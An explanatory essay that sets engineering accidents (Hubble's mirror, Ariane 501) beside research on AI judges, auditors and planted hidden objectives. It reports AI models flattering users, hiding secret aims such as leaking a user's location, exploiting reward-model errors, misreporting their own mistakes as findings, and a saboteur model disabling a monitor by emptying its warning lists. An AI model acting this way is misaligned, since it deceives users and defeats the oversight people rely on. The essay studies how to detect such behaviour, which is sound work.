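The calculation that failed was needed only before launch, to align the guidance unit while the rocket was standing still. On the earlier Ariane 4, engineers had let it run for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, they could resume without repeating an alignment that took at least 45 minutes. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the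 same software. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board presumed that the engineers thought it unwise to change a program that worked well.

The program worked on Ariane 4 because the number never got too large on that rocket's flight path. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast. The programmers had found seven variables whose conversions might overflow. They protected only four, to keep the processor's workload below 80%, and the variable that failed was one of the other three. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. No one appears to have checked that reasoning against the path Ariane 5 would fly, which the project's partners had jointly agreed to leave out of the guidance unit's specification.

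In verification and validation terms, the unit met its specification, but the specification was wrong for the new rocket. Ariane 4's successful flights never produced a number large enough to cause the overflow, so they were no evidence that the program could handle such a number.

### Planning only for random faults

The rule that a unit should shut down after any error makes sense if errors come from random hardware failures, because the other unit is then probably still working, but not if both units contain the same design error. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board blames the rule on a culture of "only addressing random hardware failures", and points out that both units shut down while their hardware was still healthy. They could have kept sending their best estimates of the rocket's orientation.

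The rule rested on the view that software is correct until someone shows it to be at fault. The board preferred to assume that software is faulty until the best available methods demonstrate that it is correct. Under that assumption, a developer seeking certification can no longer count the absence of known errors as proof, and has to ask whether the tests could have found them.

A backup with separately written software might have kept working, for example if its programmers had protected the variable. But they would have worked from a specification that also omitted the flight path, and Knight and Leveson's programmers made some of the same mistakes as one another even when those mistakes weren't caused by the specification.

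The project also gave up a test that could have caught the fault. Engineers had planned to connect real guidance units to their ground simulations of complete flights, with artificial signals in place of the sensor readings. In 1992 they decided to use software models of the units instead, partly because the test electronics couldn't produce signals precise enough to check the navigation's accuracy. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted this reason as technically valid but thought it "clearly better to compromise on accuracy" and test the real equipment. When investigators ran the actual software with data from the flight, it failed in the same way. As at Perkin-Elmer, the engineers had preferred precision to a cruder test that could have exposed the error.

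The European Space Agency adopted the board's recommendations. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) lists the changes, which included no longer shutting down the processor when it detects a fault, using real equipment in tests wherever possible, and overlapping the tests at successive stages. The overlap addresses another weakness in the original plan, which tested at each level only what the previous level couldn't cover. Later tests were therefore unlikely to find anything an earlier one had missed.

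### A wrong standard and a copied backup

In both accidents the internal checks worked as their designers intended. The null corrector was misassembled, but the procedure correctly showed that the mirror matched it. The guidance units detected the overflow and shut down as specified. A more precise comparison or a faster switch to the backup would have made no difference.

The accidents differ in what kind of second check would have helped. Hubble's error came from the assembly of one device, so a second null corrector of the same design would probably have exposed it, unless the technicians had set its lens with the same damaged cap. Ariane's error was in the program, so every unit running that program had it, however carefully the manufacturer built each one.

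The Hubble and Ariane accidents also differ in what people knew beforehand. Perkin-Elmer had photographs of Hubble's error nine years before the launch and misjudged them. The Ariane engineers had no such evidence because they never ran the test that would have produced it. A developer who obtains an independent check therefore still has to take its result seriously when it conflicts with a more impressive one.

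OpenAI's release of a flattering version of GPT-4o resembles the Hubble case. OpenAI used users' approval both to train the model and to help decide whether to launch it, and gave less weight to its testers' vaguer doubts.

The comparison has a limit, because the right shape for Hubble's mirror was known. Its designers had specified the curve with a number called the conic constant, which should have been −1.0023 but was about −1.0132. Once investigators suspected the null corrector, they could find out whether it was faulty by measuring the distance between two pieces of glass. No such number defines good conduct. If a crude but independent judge objects to an answer that a more capable one approves, the crude judge may be wrong, so the disagreement is only a reason to investigate.

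### What investigators can learn from an accident

The technical findings in both cases are about as secure as such findings can be. NASA's board measured the misplaced lens by two methods, and the error accounted for the blurred images. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board could read the details of the failure from the memory of both recovered guidance units. These findings show that a check can share a fault with the thing it protects, even in well-funded projects with many reviewers. The judgements about people are less certain, because NASA's board acknowledged that it had the benefit of hindsight and relied partly on testimony about events nearly a decade earlier.

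Accident reports can't show how often such failures happen, because investigators study the projects that failed. Engineers who blame a strange reading on a crude instrument are often right, and those cases aren't investigated. Neither are cases in which an identical backup takes over from a burnt-out unit. If engineers wrongly dismissed a warning in two projects, there would be two accident reports, whether they had dismissed warnings in ten projects or in 1,000.

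These investigations also don't show how to examine a system that conceals its objective. The null corrector had not been disturbed since the last tests of the mirror, and in 1990 it produced virtually the same fringes as in 1982. This made it one of the best sources for the mirror's actual shape, which engineers needed to know to design correcting optics. NASA's *Hubble's Mirror Flaw* describes how astronauts installed those optics in December 1993. The Ariane software also failed in the laboratory just as it had in flight. A model with a concealed objective might recognise an investigation and behave differently during it, so repeating the original conditions wouldn't necessarily reproduce the fault.

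## Experiments with AI judges where the right answer is known

Experiments with AI judges can show how often a check shares a fault with the thing it protects, which accident reports can't. Researchers give the judges tasks with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and record which wrong answers the judges accept.

### When checking is easier than producing

Self-critique can work only if a model recognises errors it failed to avoid. This is often possible, because checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 391 takes some searching, but checking that 17 × 23 = 391 takes one multiplication. Similarly, the writer of a summary has to decide what matters in a whole article, while a critic can take one sentence and check it against the text.

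In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI published *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, an early result in favour of self-critique. They trained language models to point out flaws in summaries, including the models' own. People who read these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who did not. But a person still decided whether each criticism was right, so the experiment supports self-critique only as an aid to an outside judge.

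Jie Huang and colleagues tested models without an outside judge in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They asked models to answer reasoning questions, then review and revise their answers. The revised answers were generally no better and often worse. Some earlier studies had reported improvements, but they had used the answer key to tell the model when to stop revising. On a yes-or-no question, a model told that its answer is wrong can always get the right one by switching, without finding its mistake.

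A model that reviews its own answers can fix errors and still lower its score. Suppose it answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. If its review fixes 3 of the 10 wrong answers but makes 4 of the 90 right ones wrong, the score falls to 89. A better model has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix, so its review has to tell right answers from wrong ones more reliably to avoid lowering the score.

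Outside feedback helps a model correct its mistakes because it brings in new information. If a model runs a program it has written and a test fails, it learns something that rereading the code might not have revealed. Whoever wrote the test has already specified part of what counts as a correct answer. There is no comparable test for whether praise for a business plan was honest.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, gave models an easier self-checking task than Huang and colleagues had. Each judge compared its own answer with another model's, without names, and chose the better one or called a tie. Eleven open models judged answers to mathematics problems, factual questions and short programming tasks, each comparing its answers with those of the same seven models. They judged every pair in both orders because judges often favour whichever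 answer comes first.

Models that were good at a task were usually good judges of it, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. On mathematics, the largest Qwen2.5 model chose its own answer 86% of the time when that answer was wrong and the other was right. It still looked especially reliable, because when only one of the two answers was right and it chose its own, it was correct about 97% of the time.

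An invented example shows how both figures can hold. Suppose that in 1,000 such pairs, the judge's own answer is right in 960 and wrong in 40. It chooses its own answer in 941 of the 960 and in 34 of the 40. When it chooses its own answer, it is correct about 97% of the time, mainly because its answers were usually right to begin with. But it has recognised at most six of its 40 errors.

An answer that passes such a check gains very little support, for the same reason given earlier about values. If 10% of a model's answers are wrong, and it accepts 98% of its right answers and 86% of its wrong ones, then 8.9% of the answers it accepts are still wrong. Chen and colleagues also found that stronger models made fewer errors but were more likely to stand by the ones they made. This pattern was clear for mathematics and factual questions and weaker for programming.

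The Qwen2.5 models are old, but newer models still miss their own mistakes in open-ended work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out for the research group Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra was testing other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. The missing answers were a sign of its own error, but it presented them as an important finding about those models' abilities. Hubble's engineers had made a similar mistake when they blamed the cruder instruments for the curved fringes. One case doesn't show how often models misread such signs.

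### Deserved and undeserved self-preference

A model may also favour its own work for reasons unrelated to quality. Much of the research on this *self-preference* builds on Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then showed each model its own summary beside one by another model or a person. In one test they asked the model which summary was better, and in another they asked which one it had written.

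All three models tended to prefer their own summaries. A single model's preference doesn't prove bias, because its summaries may be better. But suppose two models compare the same pairs of summaries, one from each model, and each prefers its own 60% of the time. At least one must be overrating its own summaries, because they can't both have the better summary in 60% of the pairs. Panickssery and colleagues found that the two models' rates of preferring their own summaries added up to more than 100% for every pair of models.

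Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. After some training, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 reached more than 90%, and the better a version recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. This suggests that models favour their own work because they recognise it, although the researchers caution that the correlation alone doesn't prove this.

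In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of authorship more directly. Writing style can reveal an author, so they had models judge selections instead of generated text. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know whose selection they were scoring. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labeling it as someone else's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. Hiding the author is therefore an easy and sensible precaution.

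It may not solve most of the problem, because much apparent self-preference has another cause. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) had already tried to separate bias from quality by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with trusted "gold" judgements. This avoids calling a judge biased for preferring its own answers when they are better. But a judge's own wrong answers come from questions it finds hard, and on those questions it might accept a wrong answer no matter who wrote it.

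Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They took questions that the judge had answered wrongly and measured how likely it was to choose its own answer over a better one. Then they replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

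On mathematics problems, for example, the largest Qwen2.5 model gave its own wrong answers a 54% chance of winning, on average, and other models' wrong answers about 34%, a self-preference of 20 percentage points. This result comes from only 20 wrong answers. Across 37,448 comparisons based on four earlier studies, the control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. On one of the news collections that Panickssery and colleagues had used, GPT-4 was about 18 points less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's.

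This is less reassuring than it sounds for a developer who wants to certify a model, because a wrong answer passes whether the judge is biased towards it or can't tell that it is wrong. The two causes need different remedies. Hiding the author's name may remove a bias, but a judge that can't solve the problem needs help from something that can.

The same distinction matters for whether judges should reason at length before deciding. Chen and colleagues found that longer reasoning made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control, the benefit was inconsistent, and Qwen models often showed more self-preference after reasoning. Both results could be right, because reasoning may help a judge reject wrong answers from any model without reducing the extra credit it gives its own.

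Everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead, have no answer key. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, studied 20 models on 100 requests, most of them open-ended like this. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of ten, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within a quarter of a point. Each model then compared its own answers with those from other models that were rated equally good. A choice counted only if the model picked the same answer regardless of which was shown first.

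LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74% of these pairs. For a baseline, it compared equally good answers by two other models, and in 43% of those pairs it chose the answer that Yang and colleagues had designated in advance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite tendency, choosing its own answer in 19% of pairs against a baseline of 42%. Of the 20 models, eight favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three showed no notable bias either way. A model's bias had no clear relation to the quality of its answers.

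Yang and colleagues asked four models that strongly favoured their own output to give separate verdicts on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% without retraining, but most of it remained.

These results depend on GPT-5 and Gemini having judged quality correctly. Three human experts agreed with the division into equal and unequal pairs in about 80% of deliberately difficult cases, which is decent support. But if the two scoring models undervalue something LongCat does well, some of LongCat's preference is justified.

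The baseline also can't remove a preference that affects both writing and judging. A model that prefers short answers will tend to write them and then choose them, without recognising any as its own. When it compares two other models' answers, the designated one is sometimes shorter and sometimes longer, so the preference averages out of the baseline. The model applies the same standard when it writes and when it judges, as the flattering model does when it approves its own flattery.

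### Different models with the same errors

Developers often avoid self-preference by using a different model as the judge, but this provides a second opinion only if the two models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models' mistakes differ, using hundreds of models' published answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions.

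On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would have matched a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random errors.

Models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public information connecting them. A developer who paired these two as independent checkers would have had almost no protection against the errors they shared.

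Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for scoring the others. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A weaker model is right on 60 of those 80 and on none of the rest, while a stronger one is right on all 80 and on 10 of the rest. If each model's answers match the judge's 60% of the time when both are wrong, the judge gives the weaker model a score of 72 when its true score is 60, and the stronger model 86 when its true score is 90.

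| Model under test | True score | Correct answers that match the judge's | Wrong answers that match the judge's | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 60 | 60 | 12 | 72 |
| Stronger model | 90 | 80 | 6 | 86 |
| Exact copy of the judge | 80 | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The weaker model gains 12 points for errors it shares with the judge. The stronger model gains 6 points for shared errors but loses 10 because the judge marks its correct answers wrong where the judge was mistaken. The copy gets full marks despite 20 errors. This is a problem for any plan to have today's models supervise more capable ones, since the judge would penalise the new model for the answers it had improved.

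A judge doesn't usually grade answers by mechanically comparing them with its own. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine judges read free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions and decided whether each answer was right, without seeing the answer key. Goel and colleagues separately measured how similar each judge was to each of the 39 models under test. Their measure is based on how much more often two models give the same answer than their accuracy alone would produce.

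Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. A large Qwen model, for instance, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). After Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, similarity and score still correlated, with coefficients between 0.35 and 0.65. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites further studies in which judges favoured models from their own family.

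Goel and colleagues also found that models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' result. Part of the trend may be harmless, because the questions that better models are still marked wrong on increasingly include ambiguous ones and ones where the answer key is mistaken, and two good models may agree on those because they are right. The trend may also come from companies training on increasingly similar material. Either way, better models won't necessarily be better checks on one another, because their errors may become more alike as they become rarer.

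### Nine judges on one panel

If one extra judge isn't enough, a developer might use many. Kohli's panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main task, each judge read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. In another task, the judges chose the more plausible of two explanations. The label chosen by most of 100 people counted as the right answer.

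| Task | Independent votes the nine judges were worth | Accuracy of the majority vote | Accuracy of the best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main dataset | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second dataset | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing an explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

On two of the three tasks, the vote was less accurate than the best judge alone, because weaker judges with similar errors outvoted it. The developer still needs an answer key to find out which judge is best.

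All nine judges were right on 290 of the main dataset's 1,000 items and wrong on 51, or 5.1%. Independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one item. All nine chose the same label on 319 items, and that label was wrong on 29 of them. A unanimous verdict was therefore right about 91% of the time, whereas Kohli calculates that nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

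Eckhardt and Lee had shown that separate programs can fail together simply because some items are harder than others. Kohli estimated this effect by simulating a panel of judges that had the same error rates as the real ones at each level of difficulty but otherwise voted independently. The simulated panel reached about 94% accuracy, 22 points above the real panel. Difficulty, which Kohli measured by how much people disagreed about an item, explained only a small part of the gap. The judges also shared a bias toward the label "contradiction", which made up about half of their labels when all nine were wrong but was the right label for only 16.5% of items.

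Kohli tried giving more weight to the votes of more reliable judges, but even with access to the right answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap. Weighting can't produce a correct answer that none of the judges gave.

An error here means a departure from majority opinion, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. If the models apply a stricter idea of contradiction than most readers do, they will all be marked wrong on the same items without being unreasonable. The human annotators were less uniform, however, and by the same measure were equivalent to 5.79 independent votes on the main dataset.

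### Other families and internal probes

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether using a judge from another model family reduces false agreement. They had 15 open models from five families judge true and false claims, and read the verdicts both from the models' text output and with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to tell from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. Some researchers hope that probes can reveal what a model represents but doesn't express.

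With one type of probe, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but false agreement was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% of false claims compared with 9.8%. With a second type of probe, the correlation was also lower across families, but false agreement was slightly higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

The formula for false agreement explains why the benefit was so small. If two judges each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, they will both accept the same 4% of false claims. A correlation of 0.36 raises this to about 9.8%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to about 8.2%, provided the judges stay equally accurate. They did not stay equally accurate in the experiment, because two of the five families had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. Comparing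 only families with several models removed this difference, but the benefit was still no more than about one percentage point.

The rate of false agreement varied far more between individual pairs of models, from 0.5% to 29%. A developer would therefore learn much more by measuring a particular pair than by checking which companies made the models.

The probes did better than the text verdicts. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes too often, false agreement was 9.1% with the first type of probe and 13.3% with text. The improvement came almost entirely from accuracy. Looking inside the models did not make their errors more independent, as the correlation between errors was 0.28 for the probes and 0.25 for the text.

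To find these shared errors, Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to pick out false claims from those that both models' probes had accepted. On one dataset of simple factual statements, the 10% of accepted claims that the detector ranked as most suspicious included 78% of the false ones. The detector was much less reliable on kinds of claims it hadn't trained on. It also worked as well with one model's internal activity as with both, and probes trained simply to recognise true claims worked better still. A more accurate judge is therefore more useful for finding shared errors than a special method for comparing two weak ones. Training either one still requires claims already labelled true or false.

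### From facts to conduct

Most of these experiments concern facts, logic or the quality of a piece of work, so their percentages, like those from the programming experiments, may not hold for values. For example, companies give their models different guidelines on conduct, so models from different companies might differ more in their mistakes about conduct than in their mistakes in arithmetic.

When a model judges conduct, further reasoning probably corrects only slips in applying its standard. A model that reworks a mathematics problem can find its mistake because it already knows the rules of arithmetic, but a model with a mistaken standard of conduct would reason from that same standard when it rechecked its answer.

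Kim and colleagues' third dataset comes closer to a question of values. Twenty models rated how well applicants' résumés suited various jobs, and the researchers rated some of the same pairs by hand. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the two models' differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. The models may share a view of what makes a good applicant that the human raters don't hold. But some of the correlation could come from errors in the human ratings, because if a rater was too harsh on one applicant, every model will seem too generous to that applicant. A second, independent set of human ratings would help separate these explanations, though the raters might also disagree about what an employer ought to value.

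That disagreement is the main obstacle to repeating these experiments with judgments about conduct. Kohli could use the majority view of 100 people as the answer key, but a majority of users might well have approved of GPT-4o's flattery. Researchers can avoid the problem by giving a model a bad aim, because they then know what a judge should find.

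## Experiments with objectives planted by researchers

In these experiments, researchers give a model an objective that users or developers wouldn't want, such as steering every traveller to one airline, and then test whether the model's self-report or an auditor reveals it. Because they know the objective, they can measure what share of bad systems pass a check, at least for objectives like the planted ones.

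Researchers commonly plant an objective in a model in one of three ways. They can write it into the model's instructions, which is quick but leaves the objective in text the model can read. They can train the model on examples of the bad behaviour, so that nothing in the conversation mentions the objective. Or they can train it on invented documents about a model that behaves badly, and it comes to behave as the documents describe. A good experiment also includes models without a planted objective, because otherwise a check that flagged every model would get a perfect score.

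### Training models to admit what they did

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, used instructions to give OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a secret second purpose during long tasks. One agent booked flights for a conference and had orders to use only American Airlines, although it was far more expensive. Another planned a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address. The instructions also told the model to keep the second purpose confidential, and it always denied having one when asked.

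They then trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In each one, the assistant gives an answer, which is wrong half the time, and then replies honestly when the user asks whether it was true. None of the conversations involves a secret purpose or a long task, but after this training the model admitted its hidden aim almost every time.

The score for this test, F1, combines two proportions. Precision is the share of admissions that are true, and recall is the share of hidden aims that the model admits:

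F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The trained model's average F1 score for admitting hidden aims was 0.98. A model would get this score if it admitted a hidden aim in 97 of 100 runs that had one and falsely claimed one in 1 of 100 runs that didn't (precision 97/98, recall 97%). The untrained model scored 0 because it never admitted a hidden aim. The trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its aim, depending on the task. It carried out the hidden aims as successfully as before, so the training changed only what it said about them.

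This was an easy test of a concealed objective because the aim was still in the model's instructions. The model only had to repeat it, and did so even in runs where it had failed to carry the aim out. Admitting the aim also meant disobeying the order to keep quiet, and the training had made GPT-4.1 less obedient in general. When a developer's instruction conflicted with a user's, it followed the developer 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues doubt that this was the main cause of the admissions. They warn, however, that a model might pursue an aim it acquired in training without being able to put it into words.

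One of their variations is relevant to the problem of a shared wrong standard. They collected very hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer, which suggests that it believed that answer. Training it to say, correctly, that the answer was false removed most of its honesty about hidden aims. Training it to say that the answer was true, as it believed, restored much of that honesty. The method therefore seems to teach a model to report what it believes. If a flattering model believes that its praise helped the user, making it more honest will only make it say so more reliably.

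In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to answer a request and then write a confession, a separate account of whether the answer followed the instructions and where it fell short. Another model scored the confession only for honesty, and that score did not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and receives a further reward for the admission. Joglekar and colleagues expect this to work as long as telling the truth is easier than inventing a lie that satisfies the scorer.

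In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a percentage of all cases, including those in which it behaved well. If it misbehaved in 40% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess about 11% of its misbehaviour. Many of the missing confessions came from confusion rather than deceit, because the model hadn't realised it had done anything wrong. Confessions are therefore useful for detecting deliberate rule-breaking and slips the model can recognise afterwards. They can't reveal a wrong standard that the model uses both to act and to judge its actions, since by that standard it has nothing to confess.

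A model's habit of admitting failures may not last through further training either. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) finds that the habit is unstable under reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results. A developer would have to measure it again after each round of training.

Confessions can also be false. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes student models trained on the outputs of teacher models with planted quirks. When the researchers asked the students about their goals, the rate of confession varied greatly with the quirk and the wording of the question. A student whose teacher had no planted quirk also confessed to a specific, alarming-sounding goal, and the question largely determined the details. An auditor who gets a confession should therefore ask the same question of a model without a hidden goal.

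### Models that call themselves harmful

A model can describe itself unfavourably without being trained in honesty. A model trained on a narrow set of bad examples may also become harmful in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether such models can describe how training has changed them. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions, and separately on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure solutions. They then retrained the same models on correct answers and secure code.

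At each stage they took three measurements, all on a scale from 0 to 1. They measured conduct by sending the model 320 provocative prompts, collecting ten replies to each, and having the original GPT-4.1 score the most harmful one. They obtained self-ratings by asking the model in several formats whether it was, for example, good or evil, honest or dishonest. They also described situations and recorded how often the model said it would prefer the harmful option.

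| Stage | Measured harm | Self-rating | Preference for harmful options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bad training | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Trivia models, retrained | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Code models, retrained | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

Across the 15 versions of the models, self-ratings tended to rise with measured harm (rank correlation 0.79). But of the three models trained on insecure code, the middle-sized one did the most harm (0.56) and gave itself the mildest rating (0.28). With only three models, this mismatch could be due to chance.

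The results for the retrained trivia models are more worrying. Retraining on correct answers undid about 44% of the rise in measured harm but 83% of the rise in the models' self-rated harm. A developer who repaired a model this way and then asked it how harmful it was would have thought the repair nearly complete, when its measured harm was still about six times the original model's.

These results suggest that knowledge of the ordinary standard survives bad training. If the training had replaced that standard, the models should have behaved badly and rated themselves good. Instead, they applied the word "harmful" to themselves much as people would have. The training may have taught them to play a villain, and villains in stories often describe themselves as villains. Vaugrante and colleagues accept that the self-descriptions may be learned behaviour without introspection. Even so, a model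 can't play a villain without some grasp of what people consider villainous, so the ordinary standard must still be present either way.

The objection does weaken the self-ratings as evidence about conduct. If a model speaks in character, its self-description can change with the character even if its conduct doesn't. That may be what happened to the retrained trivia models, whose self-descriptions became respectable again before their behavior did.

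These models don't exactly fit any of the three kinds of flaw. They are closest to having a concealed objective, because they had learned the ordinary standard and violated it, but they didn't hide the violation. The training material matters because wrong trivia answers and insecure code are bad by standards that GPT-4.1 had already learned, while praise that pleases users is less obviously bad. A model that slowly learns from its ratings to equate pleasing people with helping them may never go through a stage where it would describe itself as harmful.

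### Searching for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether people could find an objective that a model would not disclose. The researchers trained a Claude model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including exploiting the reward models' mistakes. They had invented these mistakes; for example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to answers that mentioned the populations of countries. They also trained the model not to reveal what it was doing.

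Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and could search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model, and failed. Each team worked only once, so a difference in skill could explain some of this. But one would expect this result with a concealed objective, because the model's answers aren't the best place to look for evidence of it.

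People can't play the same game twice, because they already know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that replayed it many times. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, often failing because it had settled on an early guess. When many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Inspecting the model's internal workings and searching its training data were key to success, as they had been for the human teams. The agents might do worse on an unfamiliar model, because Anthropic had also used this game while developing them.

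In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) let a model of this kind audit itself. They used a replica built on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and asked three reviewers which of its answers exploited one of the invented mistakes.

| Reviewer | Exploiting answers it caught | Clean answers it passed |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0% | 100% |
| The original Llama, without the planted objective | 46.1% | 98.3% |
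| The model with a trained "honest persona" | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The honest persona is a small set of extra weights that is switched on only for the review, so it can't change the model's answers. Confession training might change them, because it adjusts weights that the model also uses for its ordinary work.

The persona's reviews often named the particular invented mistake that an answer exploited. An outsider could hardly have guessed it, so the information had to come from within the model. One version of the persona caught 96.3% of the exploiting answers even though its training data contained nothing about exploiting rewards. These are the best results from several wordings of the request, and the researchers trained each version only once, but the gap between 0% and 96% is too large for these limitations to explain.

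This experiment is strong evidence that a concealed objective can be recovered from inside a model. It couldn't have shown the same for a wrong standard shared by the model and the persona that reviews its answers. The persona learned to review from examples that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written and judged, so its idea of misconduct came from another model. Dietz and colleagues also aimed to keep only examples of misconduct in which the model knew it was misbehaving.

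### Automated auditors and their answer keys

Testing auditors on a single hidden objective can't show how well they do in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 planted behaviours each trained in four ways. The behaviours include flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. The training also discouraged every model from admitting its behaviour.

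Sheshadri and colleagues report that, before that last step, models trained on documents about their behaviour admitted it in about 51% of tests, while those trained on examples did so in about 9%. The stronger version of the training then reduced both rates to 1% or 2%. The original gap likely arose because the documents gave the models a description of themselves to repeat. A model has no such description of a flaw that its developers cause by accident, so 9% may be the better guide to how often it would admit one.

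The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It was told that the target model had a planted behaviour, questioned that model at length and submitted up to ten guesses. Another model judged whether any were correct. The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with conversation alone and 58.0% with the best extra tool, a helper model that wrote many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside its role as an assistant. Tools that read the target's internal activity helped less.

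The auditor's average success rate was 58.0%, but it succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on models that had learned from documents, which implies about 31% for those that had learned from examples. Accidental flaws mostly come from examples and ratings, so the lower figure is again probably more realistic.

Some failures came from poor judgement rather than missing evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditor sometimes saw the planted behaviour but took it for an incidental oddity. A tool that revealed good evidence when tested separately therefore didn't always help the auditor.

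Researchers also need to check that a model actually shows the behaviour they planted. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, all 56 models show their planted behaviour more often than the original Llama does. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a stricter test of 13 AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model, Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed. If an auditor misses a behaviour that hardly ever appears, the reason may be that it was not planted successfully.

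Anthropic has also tested the procedure it uses before releasing its own models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but not to hide it. In one test, one of these models had to repair a program that monitors AI models for misbehavior. The model got the program running again by emptying the lists of warning signs the program searched for.

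An auditing agent held about 2,100 test conversations with each saboteur and with two harmless versions. A researcher who didn't know which was which then had two hours to study the results. He identified all five correctly, and put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless version.

The agent's own summaries identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had scored most of the incriminating conversations correctly, but they got lost among thousands of others in which even the harmless versions behaved erratically. The researcher found them by reading the conversations with the worst scores. An audit can therefore contain the right evidence and still reach the wrong verdict.

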